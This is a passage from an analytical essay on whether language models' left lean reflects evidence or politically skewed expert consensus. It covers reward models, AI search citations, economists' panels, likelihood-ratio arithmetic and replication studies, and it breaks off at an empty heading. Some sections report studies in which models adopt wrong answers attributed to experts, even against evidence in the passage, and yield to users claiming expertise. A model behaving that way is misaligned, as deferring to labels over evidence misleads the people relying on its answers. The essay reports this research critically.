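If the evidence favours the left on some questions, training a model to recognise truth should make it lean left on them. Pythia learned a great deal about climate and energy during pre-training. Rewarding it for accuracy may have led it to use that knowledge when it scored political statements, even though the researchers had removed political examples from the new training data.

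But the training may instead have taught the models to recognise the style of writing that people usually treat as true, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. If text in that style also tends to take left-leaning positions, rewarding the style will raise the scores of left-leaning statements whether or not they are correct. Pythia was trained on The Pile, in which left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.6 to 1.

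The results by topic do not show which explanation is right. A left lean on climate and energy fits the first explanation, but the models trained on truth leaned further left on unions and LGBTQ+ rights, where many of the statements express values. Accuracy cannot explain a preference between two statements about what the law ought to allow. A link between style and politics could explain that preference, but it does not easily explain why the same models leaned right on the death penalty.

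Fulay and colleagues also tested whether simple wording could explain the reward models' political lean. False statements might contain more words such as "not", for example, and so might right-leaning ones. They trained a basic program that looked only at sequences of up to three words. When trained on the generated statements, it leaned in a similar way to the reward models, so wording may explain that part of the result. With the other three collections, its lean had no clear relation to the reward models' lean. However, the check would not detect differences in tone, and GPT-3.5 may have written one side's statements more attractively.

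Later work suggests that a reward model gets some of its preferences from the pre-trained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different pre-trained models favour different values even after identical training on people's ratings. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's positions already leaned in the same directions before post-training, though less consistently than afterwards.

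Studies of other models disagree about which stage of training introduces the lean. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models moved left in post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that pre-trained models already made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations and that chatbots leaned further left. Knowing the stage would help a developer change the lean, but it would not show whether the lean was an error, because models can pick up both sound evidence and experts' politics in pre-training.

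### Retrieval

When a chatbot searches the web, the search engine's ranking and the chatbot's choice of pages affect which experts the user hears from. Publishers also have some influence, because some block AI companies while others sell them access.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google search systems. About 9% of the citations were to news sources. These news citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets and leaned clearly to the left, though the systems rarely cited low-credibility outlets. Users were about equally satisfied whatever the politics of the cited news, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would have little reason to notice the lean.

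Part of that lean probably comes from the mix of available news outlets. Ceron and colleagues sorted 94 of the most-visited American outlets by whether they had published more left-leaning or right-leaning articles, and 74 counted as left-leaning. A system that chose among them at random would cite a left-leaning outlet about 79% of the time.

Models may add their own political lean when they choose among sources. Hagendorff cites research in which language models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible, authoritative and objective than right-leaning ones. Some of that difference may be justified, since outlets differ in accuracy. By contrast, at least one developer, xAI, instructed its chatbot Grok in 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

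### Answers with an expert's label

Retrieved text often names its source, such as a journal or a professor. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much a source label affects a model when no argument or data accompanies it. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, 300 that required several steps of reasoning, and 300 moral judgments. Each question came with a note saying that between one and nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They made that answer correct at random half the time, so on average the note contained no useful information.

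The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had supposedly chosen it.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have made some of these mistakes anyway. Without a note, they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so nine mistaken experts roughly tripled the error rate. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

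Following the experts was defensible, since real experts are usually right more than half the time and the models had no information showing that these ones were right only half the time. But each reading question came with a passage to answer it from, so on those questions the models often followed the label against the evidence in the passage.

In a second test, the models received opposite answers from an expert and another language model. They changed their original answers in only 7% of cases on reading and reasoning and 13% on moral judgments. When they changed, they moved to the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question.

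*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models often adopt a wrong answer that a prompt attributes to nobody, and that attributing it to experts raised the rate by another 12.9 percentage points. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models generally yielded more often to users who claimed more expertise. In the tests described in *Who Endorsed It?*, models that work through a problem before answering were about as susceptible as other models.

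Bajaj and Tiganj did not test political questions. A label might have less effect on those because a model has usually learned from experts on several sides, or more effect because the answers are harder to check.

### Models and a panel of economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to answer as an academic economist on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then compared its answer to each statement with the most common answer among the economists.

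The models chose the panel's most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, and most were within one point of it on more than 90% of the propositions. The average economist chose it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. A model is therefore usually a better guide to the panel's typical view than the average member is.

The models did worse where the economists disagreed or said they were uncertain. Some of this decline is unavoidable. If 40% of the panel agree and the rest split among the other options, "agree" counts as correct even though most economists chose something else, so a model that answers differently may still be right about the economics. The date of a proposition made no significant difference once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty, though the models had seemed to make more errors on more recent propositions.

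The models also made the profession look more united than it is. On average, two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists. Even on the most divisive third of the propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models answered "uncertain" 12.5% of the time, about half as often as economists who gave an answer. Someone who consulted several chatbots to check for disagreement could easily conclude that economists had settled a question that divided them.

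At least one model seems to have relied partly on a memorized consensus. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on propositions published after its training data ended. Claude 3 Haiku showed no such rise, although the test could have missed a small one.

Gürdal and Torul found different political leanings in the models' votes and explanations. On the same proposition, most models voted with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, slightly more often than with economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who are more open to government intervention. The models' explanations more often resembled those of interventionist economists. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers used Claude to imitate three real economists instead of using the economists' own words.

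### How far models lean

Most studies place chatbots to the left of centre, but their estimates of how far vary. Hagendorff, summarising the research in 2025, describes a mild to strong left lean in most leading models on highly polarised topics, with some right-leaning positions on other topics. The estimates vary partly because models' answers to political questionnaires can change with the wording.

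Ordinary users also see a political lean in language models' replies. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the replies of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. These judgments measure public perception, so an accurate reply could be rated as slanted if many people disagreed with it.

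A model's average position can also hide large leans in opposite directions. Across the 15 topics that Fulay and colleagues list, reward models trained on truth scored left-leaning statements an average of only 0.04 points higher than right-leaning ones. But they scored the left-leaning statement 0.23 points higher on unions, and the right-leaning one 0.15 points higher on the death penalty. Someone who asked only about unions would encounter a lean almost six times the average.

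## Why a skewed consensus is hard to tell from evidence

How strongly an expert consensus supports a claim depends on how likely the experts would have been to agree on it if it were false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the consensus is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who learns of the consensus should multiply their previous odds on the claim by this ratio. If the experts were just as likely to agree either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

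### What a consensus is worth

Suppose researchers who always follow the evidence endorse a claim with probability *s* if it is true and *f* if it is false. Even honest researchers can be unlucky with their data, so *f* is above zero. If *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05, their consensus has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. A person who gave the claim a 50% chance should become about 95% confident in it.

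Now suppose that politics sometimes decides the matter. A claim is congenial if it suits the politics of the community, and *b* is the probability that the community would have settled on the congenial conclusion whatever the evidence showed. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *b*, the researchers follow the evidence as before. For a congenial claim,

likelihood ratio = (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

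The table keeps *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05. The last column is for someone who began at even odds.

| *b* | Chance of consensus if the claim is true | Chance of consensus if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after learning of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.75% | 9.3 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 24% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 64% |

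A one-in-twenty chance (*b* = 0.05) that politics decided the matter roughly halves the value of the consensus as evidence. Experts would probably have endorsed a true claim anyway, so a higher *b* mostly adds endorsements of false claims. Better research cannot make up for this. Even if the researchers never made a mistake when they followed the evidence, the ratio would be 1 / *b*, which is only 5 when *b* is 0.2.

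When a left-leaning profession agrees on something awkward for the left, its agreement is as informative as that of an unbiased profession. It endorses an uncongenial claim like this only when it follows the evidence, so it endorses true ones with probability (1 − *b*) × *s* and false ones with probability (1 − *b*) × *f*. The 1 − *b* cancels, and the ratio stays at 18. But the profession endorses such claims less often. With *b* at 0.2, it endorses 72% of the true ones instead of 90%.

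The absence of a consensus is therefore stronger evidence against a congenial claim than against an uncongenial one. If a community declines to endorse a congenial claim, the evidence must be the reason, and its refusal is 9.5 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Politics may be the reason it declines to endorse an uncongenial claim, so with *b* at 0.2 the ratio falls to 3.4.

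Nobody knows the value of *b* for a real field, and that doubt alone weakens a congenial consensus as evidence. Suppose a user thinks a field is equally likely to have a *b* of 0 or 0.4. The chances of a consensus average out to those for a *b* of 0.2, so a congenial consensus is worth 3.8 to this user, even if the field is unbiased.

Seeing the consensus does little to show whether a field is biased. An unbiased field endorses 90% of true congenial claims, and a field with a *b* of 0.4 endorses 94%. The two differ sharply only on false congenial claims, where the unbiased field endorses 5% and the biased field endorses 43%. Users can't use this difference to detect the bias, because they rely on the experts to tell them which claims are false.

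How much *b* matters depends on what else the user knows. If other evidence has put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a claim, a congenial consensus raises confidence to 99% when *b* is 0 and to 97% when it is 0.2. If the odds were 9 to 1 against, the same consensus raises confidence to 67% when *b* is 0 but only to 30% when it is 0.2. Political skew is therefore most dangerous on questions where people have little evidence besides the experts' word.

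### What the calculation leaves out

The values of *s*, *f* and *b* are illustrations, not estimates for any field. The formula leaves out partial agreement and uses the same *b* for every congenial claim, although politics surely influences research into policing more than research into soil chemistry. It also requires knowing which claims are congenial, which is not always easy, as the confusion over which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want about the welfare state showed.

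Politics can influence a consensus without deciding it outright. Researchers who look harder for flaws in results they dislike still respond to evidence, but they demand more of it before accepting those results. Suppose such a community endorses 95% of the true claims it likes and 15% of the false ones. For those claims, it is about 6.3 times as likely to endorse a true one as a false one. If it endorses 80% of the true claims it dislikes and 2% of the false ones, the ratio is 40. So if politics works through uneven scrutiny, the community's consensus on a claim it dislikes is better evidence than an unbiased community's agreement, because the claim has survived a harsher examination.

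Experts could also agree regardless of the evidence for reasons other than politics, such as the virologists' fear of tighter limits on their research. A claim could go against a profession's politics and still suit its finances or reputation, in which case the ratio of 18 would be too high.

### Why more experts do not settle it

A large number of experts does not rule out a skewed consensus. A thousand specialists can all make the same mistake if their mistakes have a common cause.

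Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as the number of jobs that a higher minimum wage would destroy. Each expert's error has variance *v*, a measure of how large the errors typically are, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The error of their average then has variance

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

If *m* experts made entirely independent errors, the variance would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the correlated ones are equivalent:

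*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between experts is 0.1, ten experts count as about five independent ones, a hundred count as nine and a thousand count as 9.9. The number always stays below 1 / *r*, which here is ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used this kind of comparison to show how quickly dependence reduces the value of each further source. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, find it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually adds so little. The size of the effect varies because, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* points out, experts agree much more in some fields than in others.

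The formula treats the shared error as something that could have gone either way, but a skew always goes the same way. Suppose a policy lowers employment by 2%, but a habit shared across the field makes every estimate one percentage point too favourable. Each expert also makes an individual error of about five points in either direction. Averaging 10,000 estimates reduces the effect of the individual errors to about 0.05 points but leaves the shared error unchanged. The field would then report a very precise estimate of a 1% decline, which is half the true effect.

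Experts' opinions can be correlated even when their errors are not. Experts who have all read the same sound study will agree because they are all right, and their errors may have little in common. The *r* in the formula is the correlation between their errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth. An observer who sees only that the experts agree cannot tell whether the agreement comes from good evidence or from a shared bias.

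In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and is right or wrong independently of the others, then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. For example, if each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has a 98% chance.

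Voters may not be independent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can push them the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and method. One could try to restore independence by considering only cases in which those influences are the same. But the influences are sometimes misleading, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks the theorem's other condition.

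A later version of the theorem allows for this. Suppose that on 80% of questions the shared influences point towards the truth and each expert has a 70% chance of being right, while on the other 20% they mislead and each expert has a 30% chance. A single expert will be right 62% of the time. A very large group will be right 80% of the time, and adding more experts cannot raise that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit by saying that the group "cannot beat the facts". On the misleading questions, adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely.

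### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The make-up of a group of experts may be a better guide to whether their consensus reflects knowledge than the number who agree. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Judging a consensus therefore requires considering what else could have produced the agreement.

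Sometimes the experts only appear to agree. In 1956 leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about how much radiation was safe when they drafted a report on its biological effects for the US National Academy of Sciences. According to research that Miller cites, the geneticists worried that if they seemed divided, physicists would claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could handle uncertainty. In other cases the experts agree sincerely, but a shared prejudice or misleading evidence keeps them from the truth. Miller calls this epistemic misfortune, and thinks people in that position have little chance of noticing it by themselves.

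In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker had earlier proposed a way to exclude such explanations. He compared a consensus to a controlled experiment. If many people agree without coercion, and share no interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement, the remaining explanation is shared knowledge. Soviet biologists' agreement with Trofim Lysenko's theories fails this test because dissenters risked being sent to labour camps. A politically lopsided field also fails it on any question where the field's politics favour one answer.

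Miller doubts a varied group is enough, because different biases can lead to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An eminent scientist had seemed to refute the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely separate, but they all pushed doctors towards the same error. None was partisan, which is another reason not to set *f* close to zero.

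His own account has three conditions, each of which a field can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The experts accept the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Agreement on a vague phrase does not count.
- Several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody has suppressed evidence against it.
- The experts are socially diverse.

The last condition matters even if the evidence looks excellent. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by patient studies and chemical analyses of smoke. Then it turns out that tobacco companies helped fund all the studies. The studies haven't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the researchers' agreement, because the companies could have influenced which evidence the researchers produced.

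Miller's examples of relevant diversity include funding, smoking habits and sex. By the same reasoning, political diversity matters on questions where politics could be expected to influence the answer. American economists come closer to meeting this diversity condition than American anthropologists. But a field's conclusion can be true even if the field fails the condition. A field could have almost no conservatives and still base its conclusion on satellite measurements, ice cores and laboratory physics, which do well on the second condition.

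Some philosophers would also reject Miller's view that an unrepresentative community's consensus is less likely to be knowledge, because science excluded women and most of the world's population for centuries and still produced good theories. Miller replies that some of those theories were less secure than they seemed, because nobody was there to propose the alternatives. That reply works for missing conservatives only if they would have proposed alternatives that other researchers overlooked.

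### How one answer key can hide the skew

A language model is less able than a well-informed reader to detect *b*. The same experts inform its training text, the people who rate its answers and the answer keys developers use to score it. If three independent sources each had a likelihood ratio of 3.8, their agreement would multiply the odds on a claim by about 56, but three copies of one source multiply them by only 3.8.

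The common source also undermines the usual check on a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should be right. But the developer measures accuracy against an answer key.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 yes-or-no questions about social policy. The answer key comes from review articles and official reports, and ten of its answers are wrong, all in the direction that suits the experts' politics. The model learned from the same sources. It repeats all ten mistakes and disagrees with the key on five other questions, where the key is right. It gives every answer with 95% confidence.

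| | Model that repeats the key's mistakes | Model that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the key | 95 | 85 |
| Answers that are true | 85 | 95 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |
| How it looks to the developer | Perfectly calibrated | Overconfident |

The second model makes the same five errors as the first but answers the ten skewed questions correctly. It is the better model, but it scores lower on the test. If the developer then trains it on the key, the training will push it back towards the key's mistakes.

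The first model therefore scores as well calibrated even though its errors are skewed. Ten of its 15 errors lean the same way by construction, but the score doesn't count them. The five it does count may lean in both directions, so a developer who inspected only those would see no political pattern.

A model has some material for estimating *b*, because its training text includes dissenting papers, failed replications and sometimes the original data. A capable model might infer from these that a field has overstated its case, but whether that inference survives training depends on how the developer grades answers. The problem is limited to questions where the answer key rests on expert opinion, which excludes questions that can be settled by direct observation, such as whether it rained yesterday.

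### The case that evidence came first

None of this shows that *b* is large in any particular field. If *b* is zero, correcting a model's left lean on factual questions would make the model less accurate.

Hagendorff goes further and argues that any well-trained model will inevitably lean left. Developers commonly aim to make models harmless, helpful and honest. If a model looks left-leaning because it rejects falsehoods, a developer could make it appear more neutral by having it give fringe claims equal weight, but that would make it less honest. On this view, researchers who describe the lean as a defect are asking developers to weaken the training that keeps models truthful and safe.

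Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness concerns values. Developers train models to avoid hateful or demeaning replies and to treat social groups fairly. According to research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, liberals' moral judgments rest mainly on preventing harm and ensuring fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff notes that developers' guidelines leave out the last three. A model that follows the guidelines will therefore sound progressive on moral questions even if it has every fact right. That plausibly explains part of models' progressive lean, but it is no reason to trust or distrust what experts say about facts.

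Hagendorff also cites research in which liberals score higher than conservatives on openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments preside over better public health. This evidence is weaker because most of it is correlational, and much of the psychology comes from the field whose politics worried Duarte and colleagues. If *b* is high in that field, we would expect its findings to flatter liberals, so those findings cannot help show that *b* is low. He also cites reward models that leaned left after training on truth, but that result fits both accounts.

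The strongest form of the evidence-first account relies on how findings become political. Suppose researchers use fair methods to establish 20 findings, ten of which suit each party. The first party accepts all 20, but the second rejects the ten it dislikes. Politicians and journalists stop discussing the ten that both parties accept, and on the ten still in dispute, the experts side with the first party. Some researchers stop supporting the second party because it denies what they have found. Later observers will see a politically lopsided profession whose position on every contested question suits its politics, even though *b* was zero throughout.

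American climate science fits this story fairly well. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. University employees' donations to Republicans began to fall only after 2000. Scientists at energy companies, who had no obvious professional reason to favour carbon restrictions, also moved away from the party.

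If a finding was politically neutral when researchers established it, its later political appeal cannot explain why they accepted it. So *b* depends on whether the claim appealed to researchers politically while the consensus was forming, and the profession's current politics can be a misleading guide to that.

But this defence applies to findings one at a time, and does not extend to conclusions that a field reached after it had become politically lopsided, as sociology and anthropology have been for decades. A party's rejection of a finding also doesn't show that the finding is sound. People might reject some research because they dislike the truth and other research because they rightly distrust the researchers, and a poll would record both as falling confidence in science.

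### Can one party be wrong about everything?

The evidence-first account implies that one party has gone wrong on many different questions. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, thinks this should make people suspicious. He observes that Americans' opinions on apparently unrelated questions are correlated. In a survey of 406 people recruited online, those who wanted a higher minimum wage were more likely to think the police unfairly target African Americans (a correlation of 0.44). A single left–right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in opinions on nine issues, including abortion, guns and carbon taxes.

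Evidence about the minimum wage has almost no bearing on policing. If one side is right about all nine issues, the other must be wrong about all nine. Ignorance alone would not produce that. People who know no physics would get about half the answers right in a true-or-false physics quiz by guessing. They would get every answer wrong only if something reliably led them away from the truth, and Joshi finds it hard to think of a realistic psychological process that would do so across unrelated subjects. He concludes that partisans on both sides should become less confident.

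Distrust of experts could be such a process, because a person who rejected whatever reliable experts said would be wrong again and again. Joshi gives several reasons to doubt this. Conservatives don't reject expertise in general, and their views on economic policy are often closer to economists' views than liberals' are. Belief in astrology is more common among liberals. People on both sides misread data that contradicts their politics, and those who are better with numbers can be more polarised. Finally, a politically uniform research group may accept some conclusions without enough evidence, so distrusting it need not be a mistake.

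These replies work well against the idea that one party is the party of science on every subject. They are weaker against the narrower claim that one party is wrong about climate change or vaccines, because it may have rejected experts for reasons particular to those subjects. Some of the nine issues also depend on values, so research can only partly answer them.

Joshi's argument is about voters, who hold opinions on many unrelated issues. A climatologist's professional opinion covers the climate and not abortion or guns. But someone who takes every answer from experts, as a deferring AI largely does, ends up with a position on everything that experts study. If nearly all of those positions suited one party, the puzzle would return. Either the other party was wrong on a long list of unrelated questions, or something besides the evidence had shaped the list. The example of the 20 findings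 shows how a party could end up wrong on so many questions by choosing which findings to dispute.

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, argues that a cluster of opinions can be a good sign, because independent thinkers cluster around the truth. He imagines people who think for themselves about a set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and have a 60% chance of being right on each. If a million such people answer ten questions, only about 6,000 will get everything right, but every other set of answers will be less common. About 4,000 people will give each set with a single mistake, and about 100 will get all ten wrong.

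Other people copy an opinion leader and form a second cluster around his beliefs. The leader is also right 60% of the time, so his followers repeat his mistakes without being reliably wrong, which Joshi thought they would have to be. In this model, someone who belongs to one of two clusters and has no other information should be nearly certain of the answers the clusters share, and should put the chance of being right at about 50% on each answer where they differ.

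Hedden's reply depends on the same assumption that caused problems for Condorcet. Hedden's independent thinkers cluster around the truth because they make their errors separately and each is better than chance on every question. If a shared concept or method misleads them on a question, they will cluster around the wrong answer and feel just as independent. Hedden acknowledges that the model is unrealistic in many respects, and that the cluster around the truth need not be either of the two main parties.

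Applied to experts, the dispute ends in a stalemate. Members of a profession who hold similar opinions on many questions could have found the truth independently or learned their opinions from one another. Hedden says that telling these cases apart requires symmetry-breaking evidence, which would look different in each. He suggests examining the direct evidence on each question, or how tightly the experts' opinions cluster. Followers should give identical answers, while independent thinkers should scatter a little around the truth, although he notes that this difference disappears if followers copy their leader only some of the time.

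### What each account predicts

Both accounts fit the facts that are easiest to observe, the politics of the experts and the lean of the models, so those facts do little to show which account is right. The accounts differ on facts that take more work to collect. Even there, the predictions in the table are only tendencies, and a result that matches one could have another explanation. For example, a conservative specialist may reject a consensus because of his own bias, not his colleagues'. A field could also fit one account on some questions and the other on the rest.

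| What one could observe | If politics shaped the consensus | If evidence shaped the consensus and the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lean left and their consensus suits the left | Yes | Yes |
| A model trained to match authoritative text leans left | Yes | Yes |
| Order of events | The field leans first, and agreement follows without decisive new data | Agreement follows new data, and the experts' politics or a party's position changes later |
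| Repeated studies | Congenial findings fail more often than uncongenial ones | Both kinds fail about equally often |
| Evidence needed for acceptance | Less for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones | About the same for both |
| Specialists with minority politics who see the same evidence | Many reject the consensus | Most accept it |
| Specialists in countries where the question has different politics | They often reach a different conclusion | They reach much the same conclusion |
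| Forecasts that events later check | Errors mostly favour the experts' politics | Errors fall on both sides |
| A model scored against events instead of expert opinion | Its lean on factual questions shrinks | Its lean on factual questions remains |

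## Testing the expert consensus for political skew

Researchers have looked for political skew in expert consensus by comparing economists of different politics, repeating published studies, checking old forecasts and examining how medical bodies in different countries read the same evidence. None of these tests measures *b*, the chance that a community would have reached the congenial conclusion whatever the evidence showed, but each can make a high or low value more plausible on particular questions.

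### Economists of different politics

If a consensus came from evidence, most specialists whose politics conflict with it should still accept it. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for this pattern in the University of Chicago's panel of prominent economists, which Gürdal and Torul later used to test language models. The panel then had 41 members from seven leading American departments, who had answered 80 policy questions.

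Only 6% of the answers contradicted the panel's majority view, although "uncertain" did not count as a contradiction. Economists were eight percentage points less likely to contradict the majority on a question with a large literature than on one with none. They were most divided on whether fracking for natural gas would significantly boost American exports, a question with no obvious party line.

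To look for political camps, Gordon and Dahl chose questions on which faith in markets or concern about inequality might decide the answer, and marked one answer to each as the free-market one. If the panel had two camps, some members would keep choosing that answer and others would keep rejecting it. But the responses were close to what would be expected if all members were equally likely to choose the free-market answer to any given question (*p* = 0.70). Economists who had worked in Washington for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other two members.

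Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, studied the same panel after it had grown to 51 members and nearly 200 questions, and did find a political pattern. The single scale that best accounted for the economists' answers across all the questions ran from support for markets to support for government intervention. Economists who thought school vouchers improved education, for example, were also more likely to doubt the benefits of the 2009 economic stimulus. The scale accounted for 10–12% of the variation in answers, more than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Economists with Republican ties were further towards the market end.

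These results are compatible, because a panel can agree on most questions while its remaining disagreements follow political lines. The choice of questions also raised the level of agreement, since some had textbook answers, such as whether a gold standard would be an improvement. On 30% of the questions, nobody took the side opposite the most common view.

The panel is also poorly suited to detecting conservative dissent. Only five members in Van Gunten and colleagues' analysis had Republican ties. If one in five such economists rejected a conclusion, a group of five would still accept it unanimously about a third of the time. Jelveh and colleagues, who predicted economists' politics from their writing, estimate that the panel is more Democratic than the profession. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a critique of Gordon and Dahl, cites a wider survey in which professors who voted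 Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican. In *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, Van Gunten (2023) also found both political alignment and fairly high agreement in a representative survey.

Experts' confidence does not show which of their disagreements are political. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, found that panel members whose answers put them at either end of the ideological scale were more certain than their colleagues on questions about markets and government, and that some of them confidently held opposing views.

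The comparisons suggest a low *b* for economists' views on well-studied questions, but allow for more political influence on matters such as the minimum wage and the stimulus. They can understate the influence of politics, because people who reject a field's assumptions may never join it, and the conservatives who do may be those most likely to agree with their colleagues. They can also overstate it, because an economist may have acquired Republican ties as a result of what he concluded about the stimulus.

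Most other social sciences have too few conservatives to compare. Jussim (2023) suggests that a field's scepticism on politicised topics starts to fail when the left outnumbers the right by about 3:1, but calls this a guess. Economics is close to that ratio, while sociology is far beyond it.

### Changing the name on a statement

Researchers can work around the shortage of conservatives by holding a claim constant and changing its apparent politics. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. They randomly assigned some participants to see a mainstream economist's name on a statement, others to see the name of someone less mainstream, usually further left, and a third group to see no names at all.

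Average agreement was 3.6 on a five-point scale with the mainstream name. It fell by 0.26 points with the less mainstream name and by 0.41 points with no name. Yet 82% of participants said people should reject an argument only on its substance.

The table breaks down the falls by the participants' own politics, in standard deviations (one standard deviation is a little over a point on the scale).

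| Economist's politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |

A participant could reasonably treat an author's name as evidence, because the statements were dense and open to interpretation, and a respected author is more likely to have meant something defensible. Javdani and Chang reply that if mainstream authors were just more reliable, economists of every political view should have reacted alike. Instead, naming a less mainstream author had nearly eight times as much effect on the far right as on the far left. They attribute that difference to ideology. Agreement also fell when no author was named, by a similar amount across political views, and they attribute that fall to deference to authority.

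Their answer is good but not decisive. Economists with different politics have read different things and may honestly disagree about whose work is reliable. Participants who saw no names also read a notice that the researchers had left the names out so that people would judge only the content. This notice may have made them more critical. About 15% of the invited economists took part.

The experiment shows that an author's apparent politics can affect how experts judge a claim, but it provides little support for a leftward skew. The strongest political reaction came from economists on the right, who responded less favourably to authors on the left. Attaching any eminent name to a claim had a larger effect, which is a reason to think that economists' errors are correlated and that their agreement is therefore weaker evidence.

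### Repeating the studies

Neither of these tests shows whether the experts are right. Replication comes closer, because researchers repeat a study with new participants to see whether the result holds. If psychologists accept findings that suit their politics on weaker evidence, those findings should fail to replicate more often than others.

*Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills, Brady and colleagues, 2020) examined 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had tried to repeat, with more than 1.3 million participants in total. Psychology doctoral students and then a sample of the American public, both politically mixed, read the abstracts and rated how liberal or conservative the findings were. Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, regardless of the raters' politics. The strength of the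 original statistical evidence predicted replication much better than political slant did.

Findings with a strong slant in either direction were somewhat less likely to replicate. The Psychologist reports that research was 34% less likely to replicate if the students rated it as more slanted, but only 6% less likely if the public did. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on who rates the slant.

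A study of this size could have missed a modest skew. With the values used earlier (*s* at 0.9, *f* at 0.05 and even prior odds on each claim), a *b* of 0.2 would mean that about 79% of the congenial claims a field accepts are true, compared with 95% of the uncongenial ones. If replications succeed for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, they would succeed for about 64% of the accepted congenial claims and 76% of the accepted uncongenial ones. With 97 studies of each kind, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten, but they would detect a *b* of 0.5 more than nine times in ten.

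Even those figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that every study is politically charged, and much of psychology is not. The 194 articles were also not a representative sample. PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* quotes the researchers' warning that they could include only studies with readily available replication data.

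A successful replication can also repeat the original mistake. Duarte and colleagues criticised a study of environmental denial, and repeating that study with the same questionnaire would probably produce the same numbers and the same misleading label. Replication tests whether a result is stable, so it catches chance findings better than it catches assumptions that researchers share. It also tests single findings, whereas a consensus may rest on dozens of them or on a reviewer's choice among them.

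### Checking forecasts against events

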